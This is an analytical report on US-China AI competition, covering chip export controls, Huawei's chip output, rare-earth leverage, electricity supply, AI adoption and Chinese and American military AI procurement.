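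On this measure, a listed company can grow and still count as having lost revenue, if similar companies grew faster.

Listing reduced revenue by an estimated 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. These declines grew over time, and revenue fell especially quickly at electronics and computer companies. But listing had no significant effect on the surviving companies' ability to cover their debts.

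Albertson and colleagues could not check whether owners moved business to new companies that were not on the list. If they did, the losses could be overstated. The sample also left out companies without at least three years of accounts after they were put on the list, so it offers little evidence about those that closed quickly. The study covers bans on named companies, not the countrywide restrictions on AI chips.

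Other research supports the critics. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of a 2007 American rule on exports with possible military uses. The study found that affected Chinese companies increased their research spending by roughly 50% and patented more. Several studies of the Entity List also found increases in research or patenting. However, a company that has to reinvent a part it used to import may spend more on research just to keep making the same product.

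Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from other countries. In one of their examples, Chinese companies bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales too. Controls can therefore create business for Chinese suppliers and for foreign suppliers whose governments have not imposed similar restrictions.

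### Efficiency and open models

The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and 0.012 per project associated with the United States. The difference is one extra copy per project about every eight weeks, and it was largest around controls that directly restricted compute.

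After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to compressing models and running them cheaply. Jin and colleagues present these changes as associated with the controls, not as proven effects of them. China was already promoting open-source software before 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls but did not offer it in China, which gave developers there another reason to use open models.

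A shortage of chips does give labs a reason to save compute. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek has developed a method called sparse attention, in which the model selects a limited number of earlier tokens to compare with each new one. If it selected 2,000 each time, it would need only about 200 million comparisons, plus some compute to make the selection. Chan notes that Moonshot has developed a different method for processing long texts more efficiently.

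American labs can also use Chinese labs' methods once they are published. If the controls led Chinese labs to develop better methods, those methods may therefore have reduced the harm to China without narrowing its gap with the United States.

### Which chips Chinese labs train on

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, so those models show what a Chinese lab could do under the first, weaker version of the controls.

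A lack of chips was probably not the main reason DeepSeek later failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. On paper, about 12,700 of Huawei's 910Cs match 10,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Getting thousands of chips to work together for weeks without errors is harder than getting enough chips. Huawei's engineers can get better at this with practice, and demand from Chinese labs gives them more practice.

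The hardware used to train the newest models is less certain. Attendees at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 said Chinese labs were still training mainly on Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had all come out in the previous three months, so at least some of them probably relied on American chips. But the attendees were describing the industry in general, and their accounts do not establish which chips Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek used for a particular model.

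Chinese chips play a larger role in running models than in training them. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for running models and, Chan notes, has made it more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software so developers can switch more easily. DeepSeek's reported order for the faster 950DT could be for running models or for another attempt at training, since Huawei designed that chip for both.

This division of work partly supports each side. Labs would have little reason to rent chips abroad for training if Chinese ones were as good. But when labs run models on Huawei's chips, Huawei gains revenue and experience with customers' software, which could help it become a serious supplier for training.

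### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, and comparing the years before and after October 2022 is a poor substitute because China's self-reliance policy was already well under way. A technical plan from September 2015 set targets for Chinese-made immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, CSIS notes.

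China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls on those machines. Tesla's factory in Shanghai helped Chinese suppliers become strong enough to serve Tesla's competitors. Allen argues that foreign companies can speed up Chinese industry by selling to Chinese companies and teaching them, as well as by staying away. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese customers, solved problems in their factories and sometimes did research on advanced processes for them. Without the controls, some of that help would presumably have continued.

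Stockpiles delayed the effects of the memory controls. Production grew in 2025 while Huawei was still using up its foreign memory, which could have suggested that the controls had failed. A sharp fall in 2027 could likewise be mistaken for lasting success, since it may be temporary if CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory grows quickly.

Enforcement also varied. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed reportedly continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers even after Nvidia stopped selling to it. He also describes a gap in the rules that lets sellers supply AI chips to Chinese companies' US operations without a licence. Weak results can therefore mean either that denying China chips does little good or that the United States never fully denied them.

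Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones, as Albertson and colleagues did, removes some of these problems. But fear of future controls can also change how unlisted companies behave, as YMTC's campaign shows. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would require a public assessment of how the controls have affected China's military, industry and AI, according to congress.wiki's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). Better data would help the assessment's writers, but they would still have to estimate what China would have done without the controls.

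### Chip controls and machine controls

The evidence that the controls have restricted China's access to AI chips is fairly strong. Chinese labs have paid for smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and turned away customers, which they would have little reason to do if good chips were easy to buy. The controls have also helped Huawei find customers, but a large part of its production has depended on foreign dies and memory. That part of its growth came more from gaps in the controls than from Chinese self-reliance.

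Even if the controls speed up China's chip industry, the gain could take a long time to exceed the loss. In an invented example, the controls block 2 million H100e of imports every year but raise China's domestic production by 200,000 H100e in the first year, 400,000 in the second, and so on. The extra production would match the lost imports in the tenth year, and China would need about 20 years in total to make up for all the compute it had lost. Faster growth would shorten the wait. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI by 2030 therefore has much more reason to support the controls than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

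The effect of the controls on chipmaking machines depends on the type of machine. They have worked best on EUV lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped the sale of one to SMIC in 2019, and SMIC still has to make its best chips with slower, more error-prone methods. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's until at least 2030. China started producing its own immersion lithography machines in 2026, but this was more than a year later than the 2015 plan called for, so it is hard to argue that the controls put China ahead of schedule.

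The critics' argument that controls speed up self-reliance is stronger for etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Fear of losing foreign tools helped persuade Chinese factories to try domestic ones. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6% in 2023, while another estimate put it at 15%. The share reported for 2025 was 35%, a large increase even though the figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

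Even here, the controls may not be the only cause of progress. Allen found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Growth may have slowed because the 2022 rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, and because Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines. The three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, so for most of that time the controls had not yet given Chinese toolmakers a market free of foreign competition. Allen's figures end just before the jump in the share of Chinese tools.

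CSIS also credits the controls with a shift towards Chinese-made chips of older types. Most of those chips were never under the general controls, so if the controls caused the shift, it was mainly by raising fears of what Washington might restrict next. But China was expanding its production of older chips long before 2022.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Several developments could help separate the two claims.

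| Development | Result that would support denial | Result that would support faster self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei uses up its foreign memory | Its output with Chinese memory stays near 1 million H100e in 2028 | Its output with Chinese memory is several times that |
| The limit on renting chips abroad takes full effect in February 2027 | Chinese models fall further behind over several releases | They keep pace using Chinese chips |
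| American chips reach China in large numbers | Huawei still sells everything it can make | Huawei loses orders and cuts production |
| SMIC loses access to new ASML immersion machines | Its expansion stalls | It keeps expanding with Chinese machines |
| The AI boom slows | American companies that lost Chinese sales still fund research as well as their competitors do | They cut research more than their competitors |

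The fourth test may come soon, because McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports of all ASML immersion machines to China. SMIC could keep using the machines it already has, so the ban would affect its expansion first. It would affect existing production only as machines wore out or needed foreign parts.

A near-frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be the clearest sign of self-reliance in AI, especially if other labs repeated the result. Outsiders would need proof of which chips the lab used and where their memory came from. An Ascend chip with smuggled Korean memory would show that Huawei's design and software had improved, but not that China could replace the imported memory.

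## What each country still depends on others for

Neither country can build advanced AI chips and the data centres around them without foreign help, so neither has the self-reliance that parity of supply requires. China's largest gaps are lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States can buy both from friendly countries, but it also needs minerals for which China does nearly all the refining. In 2025 Beijing used that dependence to get Washington to suspend an export control.

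### What the United States buys abroad

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, compared countries' chipmaking capacity in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The research firm Counterpoint tracks memory shipments, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Geological Survey (USGS) track minerals.

| Product | Main foreign source | Share of world supply |
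|---|---|---|
| Logic chips below 10 nanometres | Taiwan | 69% of capacity in 2022; South Korea had the rest |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 79% of shipments in mid-2025; the American company Micron had 21% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | About 91% in 2024 |
| Finished rare-earth magnets | China | About 94% in 2024 |
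| Newly produced gallium | China | About 99% in 2024 |

The dependence on South Korea and the Netherlands is the least worrying for Washington, because both are allies and ASML needs American parts, including the light source for its EUV machines, which a subsidiary in San Diego makes. Taiwan is friendly too, but China claims the island and could try to blockade it. In 2021 the same two American organisations estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. A blockade would also cut China off from the chips it buys from Taiwan, so Beijing is unlikely to threaten one in an ordinary trade dispute.

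Minerals are much easier to withhold. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of them go into strong magnets for motors, hard drives and missiles. Manufacturers also coat the inside of etching machines with compounds of yttrium, one of the 17. Gallium, which is not a rare earth, is used in radio, laser and power chips. The USGS estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American output by $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01% of the economy. The danger to a single factory is much greater, because it cannot finish a car or a chipmaking machine that lacks one cheap magnet.

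### The CHIPS Act, Arizona and Intel

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion of its $52.7 billion for factories and added a 25% tax credit for investment in them, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC received a grant of up to $6.6 billion. The company planned to invest $12 billion in Arizona when it announced its first plant there in 2020, and had raised that to $165 billion by March 2025.

TSMC's first Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2024. TSMC originally planned for it to make 20,000 wafers a month. That is 240,000 a year, or about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million wafers the company could make in 2024. That total includes many older chips, so the plant's share of advanced production is larger. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Arizona, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.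 Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in 2028.

In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the only American company that develops its own leading-edge chipmaking processes. The government paid $8.9 billion, all from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. The deal therefore brought Intel little extra money, and it did not directly solve the company's main problem as a foundry, a lack of large outside customers.

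The 2024 industry study projected that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, up from nothing in 2022, while Taiwan would still have 47%. TSMC has since greatly expanded its plans for Arizona, so the American share could be higher. Even so, American companies will probably need Taiwanese factories for most of their best chips into the 2030s.

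### How China used rare earths

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for magnets and seven rare earths. The rare earths include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Officials could delay the licences, though the requirement was not a ban. Ganglani (2026) recalls in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that shortages soon threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May.

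The United States responded by stopping sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

A Chinese company on the US Entity List could avoid its restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Nine days later China announced much broader export controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025), they covered goods made in other countries if these contained even traces of certain Chinese minerals or relied on Chinese processing technology. The United States had long applied the same principle to chips through its foreign direct product rule. China's commerce ministry also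 said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, so the controls could have affected TSMC, Samsung and their suppliers.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year for companies in all countries, not only China. It also cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

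This is good evidence that China's hold on minerals can change American technology policy, because each government dropped a specific measure in return for the other doing the same. But the main American controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines stayed in force. A month later Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China, though this was not among the published terms.

The truce also left China with most of its leverage. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for American buyers, which it called the "de facto removal" of all the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. But exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements controlled in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing can therefore slow shipments without formally breaking the agreement.

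### The summits of 2026

The United States continued to complain about the supply of critical minerals through three Trump–Xi meetings. In Beijing in May, China agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The two governments also set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. Two months later, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the Senate that the United States was still not getting enough critical minerals, according to Seth's *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (2026).

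When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders endorsed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and agreed to extend the truce. They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Greer later said the two sides had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but settled for a two-month one because of doubts about compliance (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

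Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on chip exports and rentals took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments call "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and in the Chinese account Trump said that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. The day's talks produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

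The next day Greer said a longer truce depended largely on whether "we get the rare earths in the volume and pace that we need". He said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences. Greer expected shipments to rise and both sides to create the conditions for an extension. He described the new chip rule as closing loopholes and said any Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate. China's commerce ministry had already expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule.

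The measures that each government could revive or tighten stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Measure | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets (April 2025) | China | In force |
| Wider controls, including on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (2024) | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
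| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to the US military (2024) | China | In force |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | United States | In force, and stricter since November 2026 |

The gallium date comes from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives 10 January as the date for the American rule, the same date China's commerce ministry gave for its own October controls. Trump and Xi may settle the matter earlier, since they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December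 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Electricity

China needs no foreign help to power its data centres, and it is adding electricity much faster than the United States. The figures below come from China's National Energy Administration and the US Energy Information Administration.

| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity at the end of the year | About 3,890 gigawatts | About 1,300 gigawatts |
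| Capacity added during the year | About 540 gigawatts | About 53 gigawatts |
| Electricity used | About 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours | About 4.2 trillion kilowatt-hours |

The ten-to-one difference in new capacity overstates China's advantage, because about four-fifths of what China added was solar and wind power, which produce well below full capacity on average. China also needs much of the new supply for other purposes. Its total electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, an increase equivalent to 57 gigawatts running day and night.

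American data centres often have to wait for a connection to the grid. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility for the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said the biggest new projects might wait up to seven years. New American power plants typically take about five years from applying for a connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Good figures for China are scarce, but waits are probably shorter where state-owned grid companies have built lines ahead of demand. Some American developers avoid the queue by installing gas turbines next to the data centre.

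Cheap power can easily cover the running costs of less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts to perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 draws 145 kilowatts for 180,000 trillion. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, or about 335 kilowatts to match one Nvidia rack. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese local governments had cut the price for data centres with domestic chips to about 5.6 US cents a kilowatt-hour. American industry paid about 9.1 cents on average. For a year of continuous use, the bills would be:

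Huawei in China: 335 × 8,760 hours × $0.056 ≈ $164,000

Nvidia in the United States: 145 × 8,760 hours × $0.091 ≈ $116,000

The Chinese operator pays about $48,000 more, less than 2% of the roughly $3 million that an NVL72 costs, so the price of electricity is a minor part of the comparison.

But electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, one H100e takes about 1.8 kilowatts, so Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026, 880,000 H100e, would need only 1.6 gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e would take about 42 gigawatts. China could probably supply that much power, given the forecast of 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, but it would also need 26 times Huawei's chip output.

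Power matters more as a possible limit on the United States. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 will need about 12 gigawatts, assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the rack but not cooling. Many of them will go to American data centres. If half of all these chips sat idle for lack of a grid connection, Nvidia would still lead Huawei by 13 to one in new working compute. A power shortage could therefore reduce the American advantage considerably, but only an extreme shortage could eliminate it.

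### How long each side would need to replace what it lacks

The estimates vary a great deal, partly because some people mean a first factory and others a whole industry.

| Missing supply | Country that would need to replace it | Estimated time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets from China | United States | 1–2 years | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 2025 |
| The same, counting new plants and mines | United States | About 5 years for a refinery, 8–10 for a mine | Goldman Sachs, 2025 |
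| Taiwan's foundries | United States | At least 3 years | Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| Immersion machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips | China | Until the mid-2030s | Low and colleagues, 2026 |
| EUV machines in large-scale use | China | Until the late 2030s | Low and colleagues, 2026 |

Bessent had a reason to play down China's leverage, and his shorter figure has already proved wrong, since Greer was still bargaining for rare earths more than a year later. Goldman Sachs's figures are more plausible for a complete supply chain, though the United States already has a rare earth mine in California, run by MP Materials. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, so that China could not put it out of business by flooding the market. MP Materials plans to open a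 large new magnet factory in 2028.

China's rare earth controls work faster than the American chip controls but should be easier to escape. Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks in 2025, whereas SMIC can keep using its ASML machines for years after sales stop. Refining rare earths is dirty and often unprofitable, but engineers outside China know how to do it, while nobody in China has yet made a working chip with a Chinese EUV machine. Beijing's leverage is therefore greatest in a short confrontation. Over ten years or more, the American advantage in chipmaking machines should last longer, provided that Washington keeps paying for mines and refineries even when Chinese supplies are available and cheap.

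## How fast each country puts AI to use in its economy and armed forces

A country with fewer chips could still gain more from AI if its companies and armed forces used it more widely. The available figures show no overall leader in civilian use. The United States appears to be ahead in use per person and far ahead in investment, while China is ahead in factory robots. Military use is much harder to compare, because the Chinese documents that outsiders can read show what the army wants to buy but rarely what it uses.

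### Businesses and workers

CSIS collected three surveys that cover both countries.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

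China leads in the first survey, the two countries tie in the second, and the United States leads in the third. The results differ partly because the surveys questioned different people. SAS, a software company, asked managers, mostly at large organisations. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, most of them small. Only about a quarter of the businesses in its survey used AI, according to figures Fortune reported in December 2026.

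Measured AI adoption depends on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%.

Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own products and adjusts for its market share. That adjustment is difficult in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps. Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million Chinese users, while China's official internet information centre counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. The official survey includes people outside working age and may count occasional users, but those differences seem too small to explain a fourfold gap.

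The headline figures don't measure how much AI changes a company's work, so a firm with one chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI. SAS did ask about full implementation, and the United States was slightly ahead on that measure.

### Robots and investment

The robot stocks below come from CSIS, the other robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (an industry association), and the investment figures come from Stanford HAI.

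| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Factory robots installed during 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |
| Factory robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2023 | 470 | 295 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

China has five times as many robots as the United States but only 1.6 times as many per manufacturing worker. Most repeat programmed movements and need no AI, so the figures are better evidence of automation than of AI use. But they show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to buy new machines and reorganise work around them.

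The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this manufacturing base could give China a lasting advantage. Robots and AI inspection systems collect data as they work, and companies can use it to improve them. Open models reduce the computing power needed to run such systems, so controls on advanced chips may not prevent these gains. But data from one factory may be of little use in another, and competing manufacturers have reasons not to share it.

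The investment figures are a better guide to who is building AI than to who is using it, since a few very large American model developers received much of the money. They also exclude Chinese state funds and established companies' spending on their own projects.

### The targets of "AI Plus"

China's main programme for spreading AI is AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumer services, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for "new-generation intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Terminals include phones, computers and cars.

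The State Council did not explain how officials should calculate the rate, so progress is hard to judge. The nearest official measure is the share of people who use generative AI, which rose from 17.7% at the end of 2024 to 42.8% a year later. Another 25-point rise in 2026 would bring it close to 70%. But if every phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the target without much change in how people work.

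A separate plan for manufacturing, published in January 2026, calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 typical applications by 2027. Officials can count these easily, but the totals will not show whether the factories became more productive.

Private companies can also obstruct the programme. According to Brookings, Chinese phones with AI assistants that can order food or book tickets by operating other apps have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat. These assistants threaten the companies that own the apps, which gives those companies a reason to block them despite the State Council's goals.

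### Ding's "diffusion deficit"

Jeffrey Ding's 2023 paper, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, measures China's ability to spread technology. Ding divided indicators from the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's annual ranking of countries, into two groups. One group measures the capacity to invent, using indicators such as research spending by leading companies and the quality of top universities. The other measures the capacity to spread inventions, using indicators such as access to information technology and cooperation between universities and industry.

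China ranked about 14th on average for inventing technology and about 47th for spreading its use, a gap Ding calls a diffusion deficit. He compares China with the Soviet Union, which did much advanced research but was slow to use the results across its economy. An assessment based on research alone would therefore have overrated the Soviet Union.

Ding's indicators cover technology in general, so they do not show how well China spreads AI. They also favour small, rich countries, where it is easier to give everyone good internet access.

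Newer data support him in part. In Microsoft's figures, the United States is well ahead in AI use per person. CSIS also mentions China's low rate of cloud adoption, which matters because the cloud lets small companies rent AI without buying chips or hiring people to run them. But McKinsey found no gap in workplace use, China has overtaken the United States in robots per worker, and China's official count of generative AI users more than doubled in 2025. China probably still trails in business software, but no longer in factory automation.

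### Foreign use of Chinese models

Chinese developers have spread their models widely abroad. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A November 2025 study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads over the previous year and American models 15.8%.

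Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve millions of customers or none. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and close to 30% in some weeks. Its customers choose between models more freely than most companies do, so the share in the wider market is probably lower.

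Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American users of Chinese open-weight AI models on 20 November 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that start-ups and large companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American alternative.

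IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the investigation's figures for two companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and guests or hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

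This kind of success therefore brings Chinese labs influence but little revenue to spend on chips. It also makes the two countries harder to compare, because some of the AI that American companies use is Chinese.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months supports the comparison. But Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer withdraws support. Beijing would have more leverage over companies that needed each new version, especially if it restricted foreign access to the best models, which it has reportedly considered.

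In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, Chinese experts called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### What the Chinese army is buying

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call the use of AI throughout their operations "intelligentisation". The Pentagon published its latest annual report on China's military in December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report says that in 2024 China invested in AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence gathering, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

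*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from companies. The researchers found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, used a language model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

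The PLA wanted AI for almost every kind of military task. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for tools to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites, and others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes. The PLA also wanted systems to advise commanders, partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement.

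Most of the contracts were small, and many had to be finished in three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas quickly. They found no requests for major weapons, and secret programmes would not appear in public documents. The requests also do not show whether a product worked or any unit adopted it.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 winners of such contracts in 2,857 award notices from the same two years and studied the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, but state companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the top winners. The PLA has therefore opened its market to newer companies while keeping its traditional suppliers.

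### Which models and chips the army uses

DeepSeek appears in PLA documents more often than any other model. Reuters found it in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in only one, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Later documents cover more developers. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that a House investigation found the PLA had explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks. Open-weight models suit an army because it can run them without an internet connection or the developer's help.

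The documents also include requests for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which can help engineers predict how visible an object is to radar and heat sensors. Another unit wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for simulations.

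Such purchases continued in 2026. Reuters reported that a university with close ties to the PLA bought Nvidia H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that China was trying to evade the controls to get chips for its military AI (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

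Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many PLA requests insist on domestic technology, which fits his argument. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so some units evidently consider the risk acceptable. The documents do not show how many American chips the PLA has.

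### What Chinese military writers see as weaknesses

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026), examines how the PLA sees its own problems. It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Most of the writers wanted AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They were also interested in using it to manage supplies, transport and repairs.

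The writers saw three main weaknesses:

- The PLA has too little data, and its algorithms are not good enough.
- Many commanders do not understand AI well.
- AI creates new openings for an enemy, such as hidden back doors, and new sources of error, such as systems that show commanders only what they already believe.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little recent combat data. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap, but an AI model trained on them may learn patterns that do not hold against a real enemy.

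The three weaknesses do not include a shortage of chips, which suggests that data and people are more immediate obstacles for the PLA than computing power. But writers in military journals might avoid a subject as sensitive as dependence on American chips, and Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not reflect what units actually do. They found little discussion of the danger that AI could escalate a conflict or act outside human control.

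### American military programmes

There is more public evidence of actual military AI use by the United States than by China. In February 2024 US forces used Project Maven, which recognises objects in images, to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Maven now also combines data from many sensors for commanders. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial language models to about three million military and civilian staff.

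American programmes also run late. The Replicator initiative of 2023 was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by August 2025, but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. The Pentagon depends on companies that can refuse its terms, whereas the PLA can use an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

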